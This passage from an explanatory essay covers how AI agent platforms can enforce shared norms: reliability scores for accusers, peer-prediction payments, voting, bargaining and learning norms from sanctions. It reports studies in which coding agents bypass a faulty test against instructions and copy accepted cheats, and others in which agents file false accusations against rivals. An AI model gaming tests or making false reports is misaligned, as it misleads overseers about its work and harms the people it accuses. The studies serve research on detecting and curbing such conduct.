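| Chatbots | Told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
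| Fishing | Given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing | Told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Immediate removal did worse than chance in five settings. Adding even a tiny model as a checker improved the score in eleven of twelve settings and left it unchanged in the other.

Removing agents whose accusations failed worked best in five settings, and in all five the agents had been given at least a hint to abuse reports. Such agents file so many false reports that they are soon removed. With fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, the same mechanism scored 0.72, the worst result in the table. It also removes compliant agents whenever they accuse somebody by mistake or the checker wrongly rejects a true report.

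Escalation came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and third by a trivial margin in the other. It never scored below 1.77. In eight settings it also used less computing for checks than plain checking did, because the system ignores most reports from discredited accusers.

Small differences in the table mean little. Ye and Steinhardt averaged each score over eight runs with different random seeds. When they tested other penalty factors with four seeds, the standard factor of 3 scored 3.40 in the first marketing setting, compared with 2.76 in the table. Escalation held up against every kind of liar, which is an advantage for an operator who doesn't know which kind to expect.

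### Honest accusers with poor records

Escalation can also discredit honest agents. Suppose that 5 per cent of an honest agent's reports turn out to be wrong. After 120 reports, six of them wrong, its score is 116/180, or about 0.64, and a single report from it no longer triggers a check. The score keeps falling towards zero as the agent files more reports, because the rule never discounts past errors.

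The problem is much worse where misconduct is rare, because most flags are then mistaken. If one flag in six were correct, an honest agent that reported every flag would have a score of 3/49, or 0.06, after six reports. This was very unlikely in the simulations, which lasted 15 rounds and in which half the agents were built to misbehave. A real platform would need to let old mistakes expire, or give agents a way to share a suspicion without making an accusation.

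The simulated agents also had a written list of norms, and the checker used the same list. If agents' owners disagreed about what is wrong, an agent with stricter standards than the checker would have many of its reports marked false and would lose influence as a liar would. This could happen to an agent that considers all theft wrong if the checker's rules allow some thefts.

Real agents vary in how often and how seriously they misbehave, but the study's scoring counted an agent as a norm-breaker after a single violation. An agent that exaggerated once in 15 rounds was therefore classed with a habitual fraud. The only penalty was permanent removal, although Ye and Steinhardt suggest that temporary suspension or reduced visibility would suit doubtful cases better.

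Another language model, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents had actually broken the norms. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, but missed between a fifth and a quarter of those the other judge considered guilty. Some reports that counted as false may therefore have been accurate. Also, none of the simulated accusers was designed to fool the checker, which a sophisticated liar would probably try to do.

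An accuser can also be sincere and still spread a lie. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester posing as an agent's owner got it to email a fabricated accusation against a person to its entire mailing list. A low reliability score would limit what such an agent could do next, but the person who supplied the lie could use another agent with a clean record. Liars could also escape a low score by registering under a new name and starting again at 2/3, unless the platform ties each account to an identifiable owner.

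### Rewarding honesty without knowing the truth

All the mechanisms except immediate removal need an authority to decide whether a report was true. Where none exists, a platform can ask several agents to judge the same act, then compare their answers. But if it pays them for agreeing, it rewards them for saying whatever they expect the others to say.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a better payment rule, called peer prediction. Its example concerns product reviews but works equally well for conduct. Suppose half of all acts are proper and half are dubious, and a judge finds a proper act acceptable 85 per cent of the time and a dubious one 45 per cent of the time. A judge that sees a violation can calculate that another judge will still say "acceptable" with probability 0.54. If the platform paid for agreement, the first judge would therefore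 earn more on average by also saying "acceptable" than by reporting the violation.

Peer prediction treats each report as a forecast of what another judge will say. From a report of "violation", the platform calculates a 0.54 chance that the other judge says "acceptable", and from a report of "acceptable", a 0.71 chance. It then pays the first judge the logarithm of the probability that its report gave to the other judge's actual answer:

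| First judge reports | Other says "acceptable" | Other says "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| "Violation" | ln 0.54 = −0.62 | ln 0.46 = −0.78 |
| "Acceptable" | ln 0.71 = −0.34 | ln 0.29 = −1.24 |

A judge that has seen a violation expects the following scores:

honest report: 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78) ≈ −0.69

false report: 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) ≈ −0.75

A judge earns slightly more by reporting honestly, and honesty also pays better for a judge that saw nothing wrong. The platform can add a constant to the scores so that no judge has to pay to take part, and multiply the scores to make careful work worthwhile.

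The proof depends on several assumptions. The judges and the platform must agree on how common dubious acts are and how often judges detect them. One judge's observations must help predict another's. Because a seller may behave differently from day to day, both judges should examine the same act. Each judge must also expect the others to be honest.

The judges must also have little to gain from the verdict. Larger payments can outweigh a conflict of interest, as Miller and colleagues note, but the amounts soon become absurd, and keeping competitors off the panel is much cheaper. In the example, a false accusation lowers the accuser's expected score by only about 0.06. If removing a rival is worth £1,000, the platform would have to multiply the scores by more than 15,000 to deter the accusation. An honest judge that said "acceptable" would then lose about £13,500 if the other judge disagreed.

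Later schemes relax some of these assumptions but keep others. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) proves that its scheme keeps honest participants truthful if fewer than half of all participants are adversaries and the honest ones are as accurate as possible. Half of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations were bad, which would put those populations just outside that limit. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proves that truth-telling maximises a language model's expected reward under its scheme, but a model that consistently swapped "guilty" and "innocent" would earn just as much. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate language models and reports that the method resists deception by models stronger than their evaluators.

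### Committees and spot checks

*Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) applies peer prediction to norm violations on sites such as Wikipedia, where it is often a matter of opinion whether an edit breaks a norm. A random committee votes on each contribution, and its members win or lose tokens, which they need to post their own contributions. A member loses one token for disagreeing with the committee, wins several for correctly predicting a guilty verdict, and wins nothing for agreeing with an acquittal.

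If one contribution in ten is bad, a confirmed accusation earns about nine tokens. A member that condemned everything without looking would, in ten cases, typically win nine tokens once and lose one token nine times, for no net gain. A careful member that misjudges one case in ten would earn about 0.7 tokens per case. With ten such members making independent mistakes, a majority would approve a bad contribution less than once in 2,000 votes. Collusion is also hard, because members don't choose their cases. If ten conspirators hide among 500 volunteers, the chance that two or more sit on the same committee of ten is under 1.5 per cent.

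But if every member always says "acceptable", nobody gains by answering differently, and violations go undetected. Alechina and colleagues expect honest judging to prevail because most members want the norm enforced. That expectation is reasonable for Wikipedia's volunteers, but less so for agents whose owners only want the tokens.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no payment rule based only on judges' reports can guarantee that honest, careful judging pays best. Judges can instead coordinate on anything they all notice with little effort, such as the length of an essay they are supposed to grade. Agents built on the same model have many such cues in common. If they all distrust sellers who write clumsy English, peer prediction may pay them for reports based on that prejudice.

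Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted evaluator judge a random sample of cases. A judge earns a reward for agreeing with the evaluator on those cases and a flat payment on the rest, whatever its peers say. They prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted evaluations than a broad class of schemes that combine such checks with peer prediction. Its incentives are also stronger, because honest work is a judge's best choice even if all the others are lazy. A version worked well over three years in a large class where students graded one another.

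An exchange could use its compliance officers in the same way, though rare misconduct makes the incentive expensive. Suppose an agent that calls every act acceptable agrees with the officer 90 per cent of the time, while one that spends 10p on careful analysis agrees 95 per cent of the time. If the officer checks one case in 50, the bonus for agreeing must exceed £0.10 / (0.05 × 1/50) = £100 to make the analysis worthwhile. Checking accusations and disputed cases more often than routine ones would reduce the bonus needed, because an agent that skips the analysis would be wrong much more often in those cases.

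## Reaching common norms among agents that disagree

Paying agents for agreeing with a compliance officer makes sense only if the officer applies a standard that the market's members accept. The agents' owners may disagree about which conduct is wrong, so somebody first has to settle which norms apply to everyone. An organisation can write a code, or its members can vote or bargain. Agents can also split into like-minded groups, or work out the norms by watching who gets punished.

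### Joining under a stated code

Cointe and colleagues call a group's collective ethics implicit if it exists only because the members' ethics are alike, and explicit if the organisation states it. In their story, Robin Hood and Little John notice that they have similar ethics and form the Merry Men to rob the rich together. The Sheriff of Nottingham recruits agents who think all theft is immoral, and his Soldiers enforce that rule. An outsider can read an explicit ethics but has to infer an implicit one from the members' conduct.

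An organisation can also make an explicit code of ethics a condition of membership. A member accused of breaking the code can then consult its text, and has already agreed to be judged by it. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier software, known as electronic institutions, that enforced such codes. Designers specified the roles and rules with a tool called ISLANDER, and a second program, AMELI, passed messages between the agents and applied sanctions as they interacted. The paper stresses that these structures do not depend on how each agent works inside, so members must follow the code whether or not they believe in it.

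Friar Tuck is a harder case, because he wants to join the Merry Men but condemns all stealing. Cointe and colleagues consider several ways to deal with this:

- Tuck sets his own ethics aside and follows the band's.
- He keeps his rule against theft but makes an exception for what he does as a member.
- The band asks for his rules and revises its own.
- Neither changes, and Tuck does only what both ethics approve, which is to give to the poor.

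The last option is easier than it looks, because Little John's rules permit robbing the rich but do not require it, so Tuck breaks no rule by staying behind. He would face a real conflict if the band gave him a role that included robbery, and Cointe and colleagues suggest considering members' own ethics when assigning roles. Strict members can therefore accept a code of mostly prohibitions more easily than one full of duties. An exchange that bans spoofing and little else can admit both a fund that avoids all arms manufacturers and one that avoids none. The stricter fund may still refuse to deal with the other, but it has no grounds for reporting that fund to the exchange.

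Members who cannot accept a code can leave and found a new organisation, copying the old code without the part they object to. Cointe and colleagues think the main difficulty is identifying that part. For trading agents, leaving may be the bigger problem, since a fund cannot easily leave the only exchange that lists the shares it needs. An exchange should also keep the power to judge what a member did before it resigned. Otherwise, a member accused of spoofing could avoid judgment by resigning.

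Consent makes it fairer to judge a group's members by its code, but it doesn't protect people outside the group. For example, the merchants whom Robin Hood's Merry Men rob never agreed to the band's code.

### Merging judgements by vote

A group without a ready-made code can vote, but voting on connected questions can produce a contradiction. Suppose an exchange counts a seller as guilty of spoofing if, and only if, the seller meant to cancel its orders when it placed them and the orders misled other traders. Three agents judge a case:

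| | Meant to cancel? | Misled others? | Guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even when every judge is consistent, a majority can accept each of the two conditions for guilt while a majority also votes to acquit. List and Pettit (2002) illustrate this discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* with a court deciding on a breach of contract. In such a case, the exchange would find the seller guilty if it derived the verdict from the majority view on each condition, but would acquit if it counted only the votes on the verdict.

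The two methods can differ even when the judges agree unanimously on the verdict. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though a majority accepts each condition. A panel that judged sellers by voting on three conditions could convict a seller that every judge considered innocent.

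A better voting rule would not remove the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists four modest conditions for such a rule. It should accept any consistent answers from the members, always produce a complete and consistent set of answers for the group, decide each question only by the votes on that question, and adopt any answer that everybody gives. Dietrich and List proved that, for questions connected like these, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions, in which one particular member's answers always become the group's answers.

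A group therefore has to give something up. It can leave some questions undecided. It can settle them in a fixed order, with earlier answers constraining later ones, but this gives power to whoever chooses the order. It can also look for the consistent set of answers closest to those its members gave. In the spoofing case, this method produces a three-way tie, because adopting any judge's answers means changing two answers from each of the others.

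For punishment, voting on the verdict is the more cautious method. A judge who votes "guilty" has accepted both conditions, so a majority for guilt always implies a majority for each condition. But each condition can win a majority without most judges voting "guilty". The difference may be small in practice. If each judge answers each question correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent, judges convict 94 per cent of guilty sellers by voting on the conditions and 91 per cent by voting on the verdict. A seller that meant to cancel but misled nobody has a 2.7 per cent chance of conviction if they vote on the conditions and 2.3 per cent if they vote on the verdict.

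Groups that adopt norms one at a time face the same difficulty. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cutting other spending in September, its earlier votes already limit what it can consistently decide.

A majority can use a vote to impose a norm that the minority finds abhorrent. When agents vote, an owner can also easily gain votes by running more copies of an agent. To find out what its members think, a platform should give each owner one vote, however many agents that owner runs.

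### Bargaining over a code

Bargaining, unlike voting, lets an agent withhold its agreement. Nallur and Collier proposed in 2019 that agents negotiate a code of conduct, meaning a set of permissions, obligations and prohibitions. They argue that people have never converged on one ethics and that every culture's ethics changes, so designers should choose a process for reaching agreement and leave the code's content open.

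In Nallur and Collier's design, agents play a tournament of different games, perhaps a hundred rounds of one followed by a hundred of the prisoner's dilemma. They recognise one another from game to game and can simulate the consequences of their actions. An agent can propose a rule for a given situation, and the others accept or reject it. The rules that most agents still hold after the tournament count as that society's ethics. Nallur and Collier reported no results, so it is unknown what codes such agents would reach.

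The design also assumes that no agent breaks a rule it has accepted, so it does not address enforcement. Nallur and Collier acknowledge that the outcome depends on negotiating strength. A fund that accounts for half the trade in a share could threaten to go elsewhere unless the small sellers let it cancel orders whenever it likes. The sellers might well agree, and the rule might last for years even if it is unfair.

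Nallur and Collier also foresee that agents may settle on a stable code that people find unacceptable. They suggest restricting the grammar in which agents write their proposals, so that the agents cannot express certain rules. This is a sensible precaution, but people then have to decide beforehand which rules to exclude, and the agents negotiate only about the rest.

### Sorting into coalitions

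Agents that cannot agree on one code can form groups that each have their own. *Building ethical collectives* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) studies such divisions with hedonic games, in which each agent ranks the groups it could belong to. A division is stable if it passes a chosen test, for example that no agent would rather move to another group. Researchers usually apply the same test to every agent. The paper lets each agent have its own, because a test reflects an attitude. One agent may consider only its own wishes, while another will not move if that would hurt somebody else.

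In their example, three agents rank their possible groups as follows:

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third | Last | The agent accepts a division if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | with B | alone | with both | with C | it would not rather go alone or join another existing group |
| B | with C | with both | with A | alone | it is at least as well off as it would be alone |
| C | with B | with both | alone | with A | no other division would suit it better without making somebody worse off |

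Three agents can be divided into groups in five ways, and A rules out three of them. A would leave a group of all three, or a pair with C, and be alone instead. If all three were alone, A would join B.

Two divisions pass every agent's test. In one, B and C form a pair and A is alone. A would like to be with B, but it could only join both of them, which it likes less than being alone. In the other, A and B form a pair and C is alone. B and C would rather be with each other, but B accepts anything no worse than being alone, and C will not pair with B because that would leave A worse off.

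To choose between the two, Boissier and colleagues let agents rank the tests themselves, then look for the division that keeps the largest concession by any agent as small as possible. In their example, no agent has to accept a test below its second choice if B pairs with C, but B has to accept its fifth choice if it pairs with A. B and C should therefore form the pair.

The choice of test also determines which agents can leave a group. In another example with three agents, two are paired, though one of them would rather be alone. That agent's test allows it to leave only if the members left behind would be no worse off. Its partner would be worse off, so it stays. All three agents would prefer a single group to their current division. The third agent, which is alone, could create that group by joining the pair, but its test requires only that it be no worse off than alone, so it does not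 move.

Stable divisions also become rarer as groups grow. Boissier and colleagues generated 1,000 random games for each group size from three to seven agents. About 80 per cent of the games with three agents had a division that passed every agent's test, compared with about 40 per cent of those with seven. These figures are a poor forecast for a real market, where traders' preferences would be less random and many funds would want the same partners for the same reasons. But they suggest that a platform needs a fallback for when no stable division exists.

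Sorting suits Tuck, who could found a band of almsgivers that never robs. But it produces several standards, and the two bands would still need a common norm for dealing with each other. It may also leave an agent without a group, because it cheats or because nobody shares its scruples.

### Learning norms from sanctions

An agent that joins a group may find no written rules and nobody to bargain with, but it can still see whom the group punishes. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that learn separately but can all observe every sanction. Each agent has a classifier that learns to sort behaviour into approved and disapproved, and a motivation to punish in line with the group. Social norms emerged among these agents. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that sanctions may be the only public signal when owners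 cannot or will not share their agents' rewards and programs, as is normal in a market.

An agent learning a norm also needs to see which acts go unpunished. Where misconduct is rare, most of an exchange's automatic fines may fall on innocent acts, even if its judge is accurate. An agent that took each fined act as an example of forbidden conduct would then learn mostly from the judge's mistakes. It could instead infer the norm by comparing how often the exchange fines spoofing and honest cancellations, since the rate would be much higher for spoofing, but only if it could tell the two apart.

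An agent that punishes whatever its group punishes will help enforce bad norms as well as good ones. In some public goods experiments, people fined generous contributors. A newcomer that learned from them would conclude that generosity is wrong and start fining generous players itself. Nobody would have voted for this norm or written it down, so a dissenter would have no text to challenge.

Public rulings that give reasons are a better source of common norms. If an exchange announces that it fined a seller for placing orders it meant to cancel, honest market makers learn that they may continue to place orders in good faith, and owners who disagree with the rule know what to object to. The reasons also help a learner apply the rule to new tactics.

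### Norms that language models propose and vote on

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) combined voting, punishment and learning from others in one simulation. Language-model agents fished a shared lake and had to eat a fixed amount each round. They had to work out for themselves how catches affected the fish stock. Each agent started with an altruistic belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

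In every round, the agents fished, could pay to punish another agent, and saw how some of the others were doing. Each agent then proposed a norm in ordinary language, and all of them voted. Everyone received the winning norm, which guided the next round, and the agents themselves judged who had complied. A run ended when the fish ran out, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

When the fish grew back slowly, groups running on the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Groups on smaller models collapsed early whatever they believed. A norm of restraint can also harm a group. When the fish grew back quickly, the smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved.

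DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit in the rich lake. They adjusted their fishing targets early and cautiously raised them later. GPT-4o groups hardly changed theirs and, like the Claude groups, typically lasted about 30 rounds. The ability to revise a norm seems to have mattered more than the agents' initial beliefs. Those beliefs also had less influence on the final norms than the model did. Models from the same company tended to produce similar norms, which adds to the worry that agents built on a few models will all judge alike.

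Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out what helped the groups survive. With neither voting nor information about others' success, groups survived for 16.2 rounds on average. Adding only information about others' success raised the average slightly, to 17.6, while adding only voting raised it to 27.1, and to 38.2 for groups that began selfish. An agreed norm may have stopped selfish agents from copying whoever had just caught the most. Voting alone did not help every model, though, and GPT-4o groups with it lasted only 16.7 rounds. Each condition had just ten runs, and newer models may behave differently.

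Nobody could leave the lake, so an agent that lost the vote had to comply or risk punishment. If the norm was too cautious, that agent could also starve.

### How an accepted cheat becomes the norm

A group's written rule may differ from what its members learn to treat as acceptable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed every agent not to bypass the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. The study covered 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, most running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

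When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each member's latest code and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who worked in teams without it.

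Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work. That gap may exaggerate the effect, because the cheats came from live teammates and some problems may have tempted every agent. The effect was still large in a later experiment, in which Vaid controlled what the record contained. Adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9 to 86 per cent with GPT-4.1.

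Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The labels in the record worked like public rulings, and the effect of a wrong acceptance was hard to undo. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent. In a separate test, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one cheat in 172. Even so, 34 per cent of the agents who saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

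Vaid's main explanation is that agents take acceptance as permission, and some agents gave that reason themselves. But the record also showed them a way to cheat that worked. Even an anonymous snippet of cheating code, with no sign that anyone had accepted it, raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. An exchange that publishes its rulings against spoofers should therefore explain what they did wrong without giving enough detail to copy the technique.

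Early warnings reduced cheating. When the cheat had no label, a message from an honest agent in the team's chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a test with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. But after the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82 per cent still cheated despite a warning. A similar note in the record itself, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

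Vaid also planted a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

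The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a different experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat started a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of these, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one. The figure fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Starting agents afresh between tasks may therefore reduce cheating, at least when the new agent does not inherit the record.

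These experiments covered only programming tasks with one kind of faulty test, and in most of them Vaid supplied the first cheat. They are still a strong reason to check conduct before approving it. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. Similarly, an exchange could have its compliance officers examine a new trading tactic and hear other traders' objections before it publicly clears the first agent to use it.
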